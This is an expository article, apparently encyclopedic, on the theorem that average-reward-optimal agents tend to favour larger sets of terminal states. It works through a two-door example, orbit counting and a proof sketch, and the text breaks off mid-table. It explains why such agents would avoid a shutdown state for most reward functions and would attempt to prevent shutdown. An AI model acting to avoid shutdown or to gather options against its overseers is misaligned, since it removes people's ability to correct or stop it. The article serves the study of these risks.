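# Why maximising average reward favours larger sets of terminal states, and what this implies about power-seeking agents

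## Markov decision processes, average reward and terminal states

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. One way to score the agent is by its average reward per time step over an unlimited future. If the agent reaches a permanent end state, only the reward in that state affects the average, however much the agent collected on the way. Suppose one irreversible choice leaves more end states open than another. For most assignments of rewards to states, the best end state is in the larger set, so an agent that maximises average reward makes the choice that keeps that set open. For the same reason, it tends to avoid states such as shutdown, which close off all the others.

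Suppose a robot must choose between two doors, each of which locks permanently behind it. The left door opens into a single room. The right door opens into a hallway with three more doors, each leading to a room that locks in the same way. If we know nothing about what the rooms are worth, the best one is more likely to be on the right, because three of the four possible final rooms are there.

The result grew out of an informal thesis about AI. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted this. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, recast this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as staying in operation, because they serve a very wide range of final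 goals. Others found this anthropomorphic. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 2015 that thinking does not imply subjugating, and in 2019 several well-known AI researchers, including Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, debated the point in public. The arguments were purely philosophical until Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled an agent that spends and gathers resources across the regions of a small universe, but their model had resources built into it. Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, asked whether the structure of decision problems alone, without any human-like urge, makes it optimal to seek power (roughly, the ability to achieve goals in general). That first version covered only environments without chance and rewards drawn independently for each state. The final version, *Optimal Policies Tend To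 Seek Power* by Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021), dropped both restrictions and contains the general statement about average reward and larger sets of terminal states.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

The formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition function $T$. At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ in its current state $s$, and the environment moves it to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the state. The fork has six states: Start, Hallway, the left-hand room $L$ and the right-hand rooms $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. It is deterministic, so every transition has probability 0 or 1.

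A reward function $R$ assigns a number $R(s)$ to each state. *A Notation for Markov Decision Processes* (Thomas and Okal, 2015) gives the general definition, in which the reward can also depend on the action and the next state. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states only, and they call an MDP without its reward function a rewardless MDP. Most work in reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and looks for good behaviour. Turner and colleagues instead fix the environment, vary the reward function, and ask what optimal behaviour under many different reward functions has in common. In an environment with six states, a reward function can be written as a vector $\mathbf r$ of six numbers.

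A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) notes that these fixed, non-random rules include optimal policies for the usual criteria of expected reward, such as discounted and average reward. An agent can therefore act optimally under those criteria without memory or randomness. A policy and a starting state together determine the probability of every trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ that the agent may follow.

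### Discounted value and average reward

A trajectory without end usually has an infinite total reward, or no definite total at all, and infinite totals are no use for comparing policies. There are two standard remedies. The more popular multiplies each reward by a discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The discounted value of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

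$$V^\pi(s,\gamma)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\right],$$

where $\mathbb E$ stands for the expected value over the trajectories that start in $s$ and follow $\pi$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value; with $\gamma=0.99$ it counts for about 90%. The nearer $\gamma$ is to 1, the more farsighted the agent. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe a second reading of $\gamma$, as the probability that the process survives each step when something outside the agent's control (an engine failure, say, or a person with a switch) may end it at any moment. On that reading $\gamma=0.99$ corresponds to an expected life of 100 steps. Shutdown of this kind comes at random whatever the agent does. The shutdown that matters for the result is different,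 since it is a state that the agent's own actions can reach or avoid.

The other remedy is to divide by the number of steps. The average reward, or gain, of $\pi$ from $s$ is

$$g^\pi(s)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}R(s_t)\right].$$

To see what the limit does, give the fork some rewards: 0 for Start, 10 for Hallway, 1.1 for $L$, 1 for $X$, and less than 1 for $Y$ and $Z$. If the robot turns right and settles in $X$, it receives 0, then 10, then 1 at every later step, which comes to $N+8$ over $N$ steps. If it turns left it receives 0 and then 1.1 at every later step, or $1.1(N-1)$ in all. Dividing by $N$ gives these averages:

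| Steps | Right, then $X$ | Left, to $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.08 | 1.089 |
| 1,000 | 1.008 | 1.0989 |
| No limit | 1 | 1.1 |

After ten steps, the right-hand route looks far better because of the bonus in the hallway. The two routes are equal at step 91, and the left is ahead from then on. A bonus of a million instead of 10 would only delay this, because any fixed sum averages out to zero over an unlimited number of steps. An agent that maximises average reward therefore compares 1.1 with 1 and ignores the hallway bonus.

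A discounting agent does count the hallway. At $\gamma=0.95$ the two routes have discounted values of about 27.6 (right) and 20.9 (left), and the robot should turn right. At $\gamma=0.99$ the values are about 107.9 and 108.9, and it should turn left. The switch comes at $\gamma\approx0.989$. An expansion that Dewanto and Gallagher trace to the statistician David Blackwell explains why the two criteria agree in the end:

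$$V^\pi(s,\gamma)=\frac{g^\pi(s)}{1-\gamma}+b^\pi(s)+\text{a remainder that vanishes as }\gamma\to1.$$

The term $b^\pi(s)$, called the bias, accounts for the gains and losses made on the way. It stays finite while the first term grows without bound, so any difference in average reward eventually outweighs it. Blackwell showed in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount rates sufficiently close to 1, now called a Blackwell-optimal policy. Such a policy maximises average reward and, among the policies that do so, also maximises the bias. Average reward alone doesn't distinguish between routes to the same outcome. If two hallways led to the same final room, one lined with rewards and the other bare, both routes would have the same average reward, and an agent that maximised only that average might take either.

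### Terminal states, 1-cycles and long-run shares of time

A terminal state is a state that every action leads back to, so an agent that enters it stays there. All four rooms in the example are terminal states, and models of real tasks often represent the agent's shutdown as one. A 1-cycle is a state in which the agent can choose to stay forever. Every terminal state is a 1-cycle, but not every 1-cycle is terminal. For example, a robot idling in the middle of an ordinary room is in a 1-cycle, but it can also drive off. The hallway is neither, because the agent cannot stand still there and all the doors lead onward.

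Entering a terminal state is the clearest example of a decision that an agent cannot reverse. Yu and Heidt observe that if every state can be reached from every other, an agent can always undo its mistakes, and the best attainable average reward is the same from every state. When some choices are irreversible, the best attainable average can depend on the agent's current state. For example, a robot may drive down a slope too steep to climb again, or damage its own parts on a risky route. In the fork, the best attainable average is 1.1 from Start but only 1 from Hallway. A choice like this, between actions that lead to separate sets of end states with no way back, is called an irreversible fork.

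Not all trajectories come to rest in a single state. The agent may go round a loop for ever, or chance may decide where it finishes. To cover these cases, Turner and colleagues use the recurrent state distribution, or RSD, of a policy from a given starting state, which records the long-run share of time the policy spends in each state. Its definition starts from discounted visits. On the trajectory from Start through Hallway to $X$, the robot visits Start once, at full weight, and Hallway once, at weight $\gamma$. It visits $X$ at every step after that, with weights $\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\dots=\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$. All the weights together add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns them into shares:

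$$\text{Start: }1-\gamma,\qquad \text{Hallway: }\gamma(1-\gamma),\qquad X:\ \gamma^2.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ these are 1%, 0.99% and 98.01%. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 the first two shrink to nothing and $X$ takes everything. In general, if $\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)$ is the vector of discounted visits to all the states, the RSD is

$$\mathbf d^{\pi,s}=\lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma).$$

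If a policy is certain to end in a particular terminal state, its RSD is 1 for that state and 0 for all others. A policy that alternates forever between two states has an RSD of ½ for each. A policy that takes the robot through a door that opens onto $Y$ or $Z$ with equal probability also has an RSD of ½ for each room, even though the robot enters only one of them in any run, because the RSD gives each state's expected share.

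Average reward is now a simple product. Multiply each state's long-run share by its reward and add up:

$$g^\pi(s)=\mathbf d^{\pi,s}\cdot\mathbf r=\sum_{s'}d^{\pi,s}(s')\,R(s').$$

Average reward depends on the environment and the policy only through $\mathbf d$ and on the goal only through $\mathbf r$, so we can hold the environment fixed and vary the goal. Policies with the same RSD earn the same average reward, so for this purpose the agent's options are the RSDs it can reach. From Start there are four, one for each room. An average-optimal policy achieves the RSD with the largest product with $\mathbf r$ from every state, including those the agent will never visit. In the example, it turns left at Start, and it must also specify the door to $X$ in the hallway.

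The equation that governs the best attainable average reward, $g^*$, makes the same point from another side. In the form that Yu and Heidt give, its first part is

$$g^*(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,g^*(s').$$

This equation contains no immediate reward. The best average reward from a state is the highest expected average the agent can get from its next state. Rewards enter through a second equation, which for a terminal state reduces to $g^*(s)=R(s)$. Working backwards through the fork gives $g^*(\text{Hallway})$ as the largest of $R(X)$, $R(Y)$ and $R(Z)$, and $g^*(\text{Start})$ as the largest of those three and $R(L)$.

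### The reward of a terminal state

All of this assumes that a terminal state keeps giving its own reward at every later step. Reinforcement learning usually assumes instead that nothing after the end of an episode adds to the total reward. In the notation of Thomas and Okal, a finished episode continues in an absorbing state whose reward is zero. This convention suits a game with a final score, but here it would give every room in the fork an average reward of exactly 0, even if the robot collected a large prize at the door. An agent maximising average reward would then be indifferent between the rooms.

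A machine can keep earning reward after it has been switched off if we think of the reward function as scoring the state of the world, whether or not the machine is running. For example, if a cleaning robot shuts down in a tidy house, the house is still tidy, and a reward function can score that at every step from then on.

Turner and colleagues adopt the convention that shutdown has its own reward, like any other state. Some reward functions give shutdown the highest reward, and for those an average-optimal agent that can reach shutdown goes there and stays. If shutdown always had zero reward, its rank among the terminal states would depend on the signs of the other rewards. An agent with positive rewards available elsewhere would never choose shutdown, and one facing only negative rewards would always choose it.

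## Why the best terminal state usually lies in the larger set

At Start, a robot that maximises average reward compares the rewards of $L$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ and heads for the room with the highest. Suppose we don't know these rewards and draw each one independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, so exactly one room is best. Since all four rewards are drawn the same way, each room is best with probability 1/4. Three of the four rooms are on the right, so the robot turns right with probability 3/4.

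The argument works for any number of rooms. If the agent can reach $n$ terminal states, then a set of $m$ of them contains the best one with probability

$$P(\text{best state lies in the set})=\frac{m}{n}.$$

The result holds whether the distribution is flat, bell-shaped or heavily skewed, provided it is continuous and the same for every room.

It may seem that two doors should give even odds. To see why they don't, take rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1. If $L$ has reward $x$, a given room on the right is worse with probability $x$, and all three are worse with probability $x^3$. Averaging over the possible values of $x$ gives

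$$P(\text{left is best})=\int_0^1 x^3\,dx=\frac14.$$

A reward of 0.5 in $L$ exceeds any one of the three competing rewards half the time, but exceeds all three only one time in eight.

The continuity assumption rules out ties. If a coin toss sets each reward to 0 or 1 instead, the two sides tie half the time. The right is strictly better with probability 7/16, and the left with probability 1/16.

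The rewards don't have to be independent either. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a symmetry condition, under which every way of assigning the same set of values to the outcomes is equally probable. This allows the values to be correlated, as long as the correlation treats all outcomes alike. For example, adding the same random amount to the reward of every room would correlate the four rewards without changing their order, so the best room would still be on the right with probability 3/4.

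### The count as a theorem, and a grid with eleven squares

Lemma 49 in the April 2020 version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* extends this count from terminal states to 1-cycles. It applies to deterministic environments in which every non-dominated path ends in a 1-cycle. A path is non-dominated if it is uniquely best for some reward function and discount rate. The proof uses the fact that a Blackwell-optimal policy maximises average reward, so it ends in the 1-cycle with the highest reward, which is unique for almost every reward function. When the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each of the $n$ reachable 1-cycles has probability $1/n$ of being the best.

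It follows that if one set has more than $K$ times as many 1-cycles as another, for some $K\ge1$, then a Blackwell-optimal policy is more than $K$ times as likely to end in the first set (Theorem 50). For example, a set of 1,000 end states is exactly 100 times as likely to contain the best one as a separate set of 10.

The same version gives an example adapted from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. An agent moves around a grid of eleven squares, and in this adaptation it can also stay where it is. In the textbook, the agent earns a reward for reaching one square, and its best policy avoids another. A sceptic could reply that some other reward function makes the second square the best destination, and conclude that agents don't generally avoid it in any objective sense.

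The agent could walk round a loop of squares for ever, but the average reward of a loop cannot exceed the reward of its best square, so the agent does at least as well by standing on that square. That leaves eleven 1-cycles to compare, one for each square where the agent can stay. By the lemma, the sceptic's square is the best of them for only 1/11 of reward functions, under any continuous distribution that is the same for every square. The other 10/11 make it optimal to avoid that square.

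Suppose that square represents shutdown, and the agent ends up there unless it acts to prevent it. Prevention is then optimal for 10/11 of reward functions, however complicated the preventive steps are, because the rewards received during those steps don't affect the long-run average. This holds even if prevention is unreliable. Suppose it works with probability $q$, and the agent ends up in shutdown when it fails. Trying then gives an expected average of $q$ times the best reward elsewhere plus $1-q$ times the reward of shutdown. For any $q$ above zero, this is more than the reward of shutdown whenever some other square is better, so the fraction is still 10/11. The fraction would change if a failed attempt could leave the agent somewhere worse than shutdown.

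### How often the larger set is best, and by how much

The count gives the probability that the larger set contains the best end state. It doesn't tell us how much an agent would lose by settling for the smaller set. For rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1, we can work this out. The best of $n$ rewards is below $x$ only if all $n$ are, which has probability $x^n$. The expected best is therefore

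$$\int_0^1(1-x^n)\,dx=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

This is 1/2 for one end state, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. Some larger cases:

| End states in each set | Probability that the larger set has the best | Expected best, larger set | Expected best, smaller set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 75% | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 10 and 1 | 90.9% | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.409 |
| 100 and 10 | 90.9% | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.081 |
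| 1,000 and 100 | 90.9% | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 and 10 | 99.0% | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.090 |

In the middle three rows, the larger set is always ten times the size of the smaller one, so the probability that it has the best end state stays the same. The difference in expected best reward shrinks from 0.409 to 0.009 because a set of 100 end states usually already contains one close to the maximum of 1. In the last row, the larger set has the best end state 99% of the time, but its expected best reward is only about 0.09 higher.

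The size of the gain matters when the larger set is difficult or risky to reach. Tarsney points out that an agent may accept some risk to reach a position with more options. Suppose the route to the larger set carries a risk of ending in a state with reward 0, and the best rewards in each set equal the averages in the table. With three end states against one, the agent should accept a risk of up to one third. With 1,000 against 10, it should accept up to about 9%, and with 1,000 against 100, less than 1%.

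These figures assume a uniform distribution, which has a maximum reward. An exponential distribution has no maximum, so very high rewards are rare but always possible. If the mean reward is 1, the expected best of 10 end states is about 2.9, of 100 about 5.2, and of 1,000 about 7.5. Each tenfold increase adds roughly 2.3, however many end states there already are. The probabilities in the second column would stay the same, because they depend only on the number of end states, but how strongly an agent would favour the larger set also depends on the distribution of rewards.

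A set of options can be worth more on average without being the better choice more often. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes and two actions, up and down. Going up leads to the first outcome with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries. One gives the first two outcomes probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2, the other gives them 1/6 and 2/3, and both leave the third at 1/6. The first of these lotteries is the one up offers with the probabilities of the first two outcomes swapped, and the second is an extra option. Up is better whenever the first outcome is worth more than the second, and down is better whenever the second is worth more. The extra lottery helps only when down was already better, so each action is still best half the time. With independent uniform values, the extra lottery raises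 the expected value of going down by 1/36.

Adding a terminal state to the right side of the fork always makes that side more likely to contain the best one, because the new room is sometimes better than $L$ when all the other rooms on the right are worse than $L$.

### Why a loop does not count as one more end state

The count works because each 1-cycle gives the agent the reward of a single state. If the agent must alternate between two states forever, its average reward is the mean of their rewards. Suppose one door leads to such a loop and two others lead to terminal states. With three possible long-run outcomes, we might expect the loop to be best one time in three.

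With uniform rewards, it is best slightly less often. If the loop has an average reward of $M$, each terminal state is worse with probability $M$, and both are worse with probability $M^2$. A single uniform reward has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. The mean of two such rewards also has mean 1/2, but its variance is only 1/24. The expected value of a square is the variance plus the square of the mean, so

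$$P(\text{loop is best})=\mathbb E[M^2]=\frac1{24}+\frac14=\frac7{24}\approx0.29.$$

Each terminal state is best with probability 17/48, or about 0.35. An option tends to need an unusually high reward to be the best of several, and averaging makes extreme values less common. The same calculation applies to a door that opens at random onto one of two terminal states, since its expected average reward is also the mean of two rewards.

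Loops also make the answer depend on the reward distribution. If rewards are uniform, a two-state loop is equally likely to be better or worse than a single terminal state. If a reward instead falls below $x$ with probability $x^2$, so that high rewards are more common than low ones, the loop is better with probability 17/36, or about 0.47. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, in its 2020 version, uses the same distribution for a related example, which also depends on the fact that averaging two draws keeps the mean but lowers the variance.

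A very skewed distribution can have the opposite effect. Suppose all rewards are positive and vary so widely that the largest of the four is nearly always more than twice the next largest. In the contest with two terminal states, the loop is then almost always best when it contains the largest reward, because its average is more than half of that reward, which is usually enough to beat either terminal state. Two of the four states are in the loop, so this happens about half the time. The loop therefore counts for nearly as much as two terminal states, whereas under uniform rewards it counted for less than one.

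The effect of a loop also depends on where the agent can stay. If it can stay in either state, it can always choose the better one, so the two states count as two 1-cycles and the loop adds nothing. The main example in the final version of the paper includes an intermediate case, a room where the agent can stay in state $A$ or alternate between $A$ and $B$, but cannot stay in $B$. Alternating is better when $B$ has the higher reward, but the agent then gets that reward only every other step. With uniform rewards, the expected best average in this room is 7/12, which is between the 1/2 for one terminal state and the 2/3 for two.

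Counting states or cycles can therefore mislead when there are longer loops or random transitions. This is why the general theorem compares the sets of RSDs themselves, based on whether one contains a copy of the other.

### End states with similar rewards

The count also assumes that the rooms on the right are as different from each other as they are from $L$. Suppose instead that $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ always have the same reward, perhaps because they are identical rooms and the reward function scores only what is in a room. The robot is then comparing two numbers, so the right is better with probability 1/2, just as it would be with only one room there. The expected reward is also the same as with one room.

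Between these extremes, the advantage falls gradually. Suppose that all four rewards follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve), that $L$ is independent of the others, and that each pair of rooms on the right has correlation $\rho$. A standard formula for normal variables gives

$$P(\text{left is best})=\frac18+\frac{3}{4\pi}\arcsin\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

With no correlation, the best room is on the right 75% of the time. This falls to about 67% with a correlation of 0.5 and about 58% with 0.9. Negative correlation raises the percentage, because when one room on the right is poor, the others tend to be good. It reaches about 81% at $\rho=-0.5$, the lowest value possible for three equally correlated rewards.

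The probability that the best room is on the right is at least 1/2, however strongly the rooms there are correlated, as long as $L$ is independent of them and has the same distribution. This is because room $X$ alone is better than $L$ half the time, and the best room on the right is never worse than $X$.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on similar end states. He imagines replacing a single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. Every state in Dreamland corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If we simply count states, going to a large enough Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. For instance, if we replace $L$ in the fork with 97 such states, the probability that the best end state is on the left rises from 1/4 to 97/100.

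Thorstad argues that either response to this is awkward. If we accept the result, designers can easily remedy shutdown avoidance by offering agents Dreamland instead. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, we give up the kind of counting that led us to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

The second reply seems right, but it weakens the argument less than Thorstad suggests. If the 97 states always share one reward, the probability on the left goes back to 1/4, as it was with a single room. The number of states in a model partly reflects how finely the modeller has divided up the world, and splitting one outcome into many near-copies gives an agent no new reason to seek it. The probability depends on how many end states have rewards that vary separately. If shutdown is one such outcome and there are ten others, one of the others is best for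 10/11 of reward functions, whether the model represents shutdown as one state or as a thousand identical ones. Thorstad's example shows that we cannot get this number from the diagram of states and transitions alone. We also need a reason to think that the outcomes open to a running agent differ in value more than the ways of being switched off do.

Even when rewards vary independently, the larger set can lose its advantage if its rewards tend to be lower. Suppose the reward of $L$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the rewards on the right are uniform between 0 and $c$, where $c<1$. The left is then best with probability $1-\tfrac34c$. This probability is one half at $c=2/3$, and for any smaller $c$ the single room on the left is more likely to be best than the three on the right combined. The general theorem covers distributions like this one, but its claim is about how each distribution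 compares with the others in its orbit.

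## The general theorem, proved by permuting rewards

The count in the fork relied on a strong assumption about goals, that the reward of every state is an independent draw from one distribution. Someone who builds a cleaning robot wants tidy rooms to score higher than flooded ones, so their rewards don't come from the same distribution. The rewards aren't independent either, since a reward function that measures tidiness gives similar rewards to similar rooms.

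Without the assumption, the larger set can be less likely to contain the best end state, as happened when rewards on the right had a much lower ceiling than the reward on the left. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* still allows any distribution over reward functions, including one that puts all its probability on a single reward function, but it examines what happens when the same rewards are swapped among the states.

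### Orbits and votes

Suppose the rewards in the fork are 1.1 for $L$, 1 for $X$, 0.6 for $Y$ and 0.3 for $Z$, so the robot turns left. If we swap the rewards of $L$ and $X$, the doors stay the same but $X$ becomes the best room, so the robot turns right. In general, a permutation $\phi$ of the states moves the reward of each state $s$ to the state $\phi(s)$, and we write $\phi\cdot\mathbf r$ for the resulting reward function.

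The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we can get from it in this way. If the six states of the fork have six different rewards, the orbit has $6!=720$ members. The orbit is smaller if some states share the same reward. A reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the rest has an orbit of six members, and one that gives every state the same reward has an orbit containing only itself. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit.

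The paper compares two sets of options by counting reward functions within each orbit. A reward function counts towards a set if that set contains an option with the highest attainable average reward and the other set does not. If both sets contain such an option, or neither does, the reward function is not counted. Most reward functions favour the first set over the second, in the paper's sense, if the first set's count is at least as high as the second's in every orbit.

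We count within orbits because there are infinitely many reward functions, and "most of them" means nothing until someone chooses a probability distribution. An orbit is finite, so we can count its members. The count gives equal weight to sensible and strange goals (the orbit of the cleaning robot's reward function includes functions that reward flooding), and whether that weighting suits the goals of real agents is a separate question.

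In the fork, the rewards of Start and Hallway do not affect the average, so take the four rooms first and give them the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to do this. Each entry below lists the rewards of $L$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ in that order:

| $L$ is best | After swapping $L$ and $X$ | After swapping $L$ and $Y$ | After swapping $L$ and $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
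| 4, 3, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4, 2, 1, 3 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

The left side of the fork is best under the six assignments in the left-hand column, and the right side is best under the other 18. The full orbit also moves rewards in and out of Start and Hallway. There are 30 ways to choose the rewards of those two states, and each leaves four different rewards for the rooms, which again split 18 to 6. Across the full orbit, the right is therefore best under 540 assignments and the left under 180. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, make the same kind of count for a simplified Pac-Man with three possible outcomes: eating a cherry,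 eating an apple or being killed by a ghost. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and death is best in two of them and a fruit in four.

Distributions over reward functions also have orbits. We permute a distribution by drawing a reward function from it and then permuting the rewards. A distribution favours whichever set is more likely to contain an optimal option. Suppose the reward of $L$ is uniform between 0 and 1, while every other state has a reward uniform between 0 and ½. The left is then best with probability 5/8. The orbit has six members, one for each state that could have the wider range. The probability that the left is best falls to 1/8 if a room on the right has the wider range, and to 1/4 if Start or Hallway does. Five of the six distributions therefore favour the right.

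When rewards are independent and identically distributed, permuting them leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit contains only that distribution. Since the distributions in an orbit that favour the smaller set cannot outnumber those that favour the larger, this one must make the larger set at least as likely as the smaller to contain the best option. The same is true of any distribution that meets Tarsney's symmetry condition, which requires every rearrangement of the same values to be equally probable.

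### What the theorem states

In the general result, Theorem 6.13 in the paper, the agent's options are RSDs, the long-run shares of time it can spend in each state, given its starting state. An RSD is non-dominated if some reward function gives it a strictly higher average reward than every other available RSD. For example, alternating between two states is dominated if the agent can stay in either.

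Let $D_{\text{small}}$ and $D_{\text{large}}$ be two sets of RSDs that the agent can achieve from the same starting state. The theorem has two conditions:

1. *Copy.* $D_{\text{large}}$ contains a copy of $D_{\text{small}}$. This means that some permutation $\phi$, which only swaps states in pairs or leaves them in place, turns $D_{\text{small}}$ into a subset of $D_{\text{large}}$.
2. *No shared states.* Any non-dominated RSD outside both sets spends no time in a state that an RSD in either set visits. (The paper requires the vectors to be orthogonal. Since shares of time are never negative, this amounts to the same thing.)

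Under these conditions,

$$P_{\mathcal D}(D_{\text{large}})\ \ge_{\text{most}}\ P_{\mathcal D}(D_{\text{small}}).$$

Here $P_{\mathcal D}(D)$ is the optimality probability of a set $D$, the probability that it contains an RSD with the highest average reward when the reward function is drawn from the distribution $\mathcal D$. The subscript "most" means that in every orbit, at least as many distributions give $D_{\text{large}}$ the higher optimality probability as give it the lower one. Under the theorem, the reverse statement is false if $D_{\text{large}}$ also contains a non-dominated RSD that is not part of the copy, so in at least one orbit more distributions give $D_{\text{large}}$ the higher probability than the lower one.

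In the fork, $D_{\text{small}}$ contains one RSD, which spends all its time in $L$, and $D_{\text{large}}$ contains the three for $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. Swapping $L$ and $X$ turns the small set into a subset of the large one. Nothing lies outside the two sets, so the condition on shared states holds automatically. The large set also contains the RSDs for $Y$ and $Z$, so the inequality is strict.

The theorem is about where an agent ends up, which doesn't always determine what it does first. At an irreversible fork, only one action leads to each set of end states, so a reward function that favours a set also favours the action that leads there.

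### The proof

For each reward function that favours the small set, the proof finds a different reward function in the same orbit that favours the large one.

The swap $\phi$ may move states that have nothing to do with the copy, so we first restrict it. Let $\psi$ act as $\phi$ does on the states that the small set or its copy visits, and leave every other state in place. It still exchanges the small set with its copy. The paper instead restricts $\phi$ to the states that any RSD in either set visits, which leaves a small gap because the result may not be a permutation. For example, if $\phi$ swaps $L$ with $X$ and $Y$ with Hallway, the paper's version sends $Y$ to Hallway but also leaves Hallway in place. The narrower restriction closes the gap without changing the rest of the argument.

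Next, we can ignore dominated options outside both sets, because some non-dominated option always achieves the highest average reward. By the condition on shared states, the non-dominated options outside both sets visit none of the states that $\psi$ moves, so their average rewards stay the same.

Now take a reward function $\mathbf r$ that votes for the small set, and let $m$ be the best average in that set. No option has an average above $m$, and every option in the large set has an average below it. If we permute an option and the reward function in the same way, the average does not change, because each share of time still multiplies the same reward. The small set and its copy therefore exchange their best averages:

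| Options | Best average under $\mathbf r$ | Best average under $\psi\cdot\mathbf r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Small set | $m$ | below $m$ |
| Its copy | below $m$ | $m$ |
| Rest of the large set | below $m$ | may change |
| Non-dominated options outside both sets | at most $m$ | at most $m$ |

The averages in the third row can change because those options may visit a state that $\psi$ has moved, for example if the large set includes a loop through such a state. But these options belong to the large set, so a rise above $m$ only raises that set's maximum. Either way, the large set now contains an option with the highest average and the small set does not, so $\psi\cdot\mathbf r$ favours the large set.

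Applying $\psi$ twice restores the original rewards, so $\psi$ never maps two different reward functions to the same one. Each reward function that favours the small set therefore has its own counterpart that favours the large set. Hence at least as many reward functions favour the large set as favour the small one.

For distributions, the proof needs one more step. The comparison in the table also works when there are ties. If the small set contains an optimal option under $\mathbf r$, the large set contains one under $\psi\cdot\mathbf r$. So the probability that the small set contains an optimal option under $\mathcal D$ is at most the probability that the large set contains one under $\psi\cdot\mathcal D$. The same holds with $\mathcal D$ and $\psi\cdot\mathcal D$ exchanged. If $\mathcal D$ votes for the small set, then

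$$P_{\psi\cdot\mathcal D}(D_{\text{small}})\le P_{\mathcal D}(D_{\text{large}})<P_{\mathcal D}(D_{\text{small}})\le P_{\psi\cdot\mathcal D}(D_{\text{large}}),$$

and $\psi\cdot\mathcal D$ votes for the large set. This is why the permutation has to swap states in pairs. The argument uses $\psi$ in both directions, and a permutation that moved three states round in a circle would not bring the copy back to the small set.

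The reverse statement fails, for example, when rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each spare non-dominated option in the large set then has a positive probability of being the only best option, so the large set is strictly more likely to contain the best option. Permuting the rewards leaves this distribution unchanged, so it is the only member of its orbit, and the large set is favoured throughout that orbit.

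### What goes wrong without the conditions

In the earlier comparison between a forced two-state loop and two terminal states, the loop's RSD assigns 1/2 to each of its states, while each terminal state's RSD assigns 1 to that state. A permutation can move these values to other states but cannot change them. Neither set of RSDs contains a copy of the other, so the theorem does not apply.

A direct argument still works in this case. Suppose the loop's average reward is higher than both terminal rewards, and each loop state swaps rewards with a different terminal state. The higher terminal reward is now at least the loop's old average, and both loop rewards are below that average, so the terminal states are now preferred. At least as many permutations of the rewards therefore favour the terminal states as favour the loop. This shows that the copy condition is sufficient for the result but not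 necessary.

When the loop is compared with only one terminal state, the option that is better for most reward functions differs between orbits. One orbit contains the reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the others. The loop is better when either of its two states has the 1, so it is better for two of the three functions. Another orbit contains the reward functions that give 0 to a single state and 1 to the others. The terminal state is better when either state of the loop has the 0, so it is better for two of these three. Neither option is therefore better for most reward functions in every orbit.

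The condition on shared states rules out a different problem. Suppose Start has three doors. One leads to a terminal state $L$, one to a terminal state $X$, and the third opens at random, with equal probability, onto $X$ or another terminal state $W$. Compare $L$ with $X$. Each is a copy of the other, so without the condition the theorem would imply a tie in every orbit. But give Start a reward of 0 and arrange the rewards 3, 2 and 0 among the three rooms:

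| $L$ | $X$ | $W$ | Average of the random door | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | $L$ |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | $L$ |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | $X$ |
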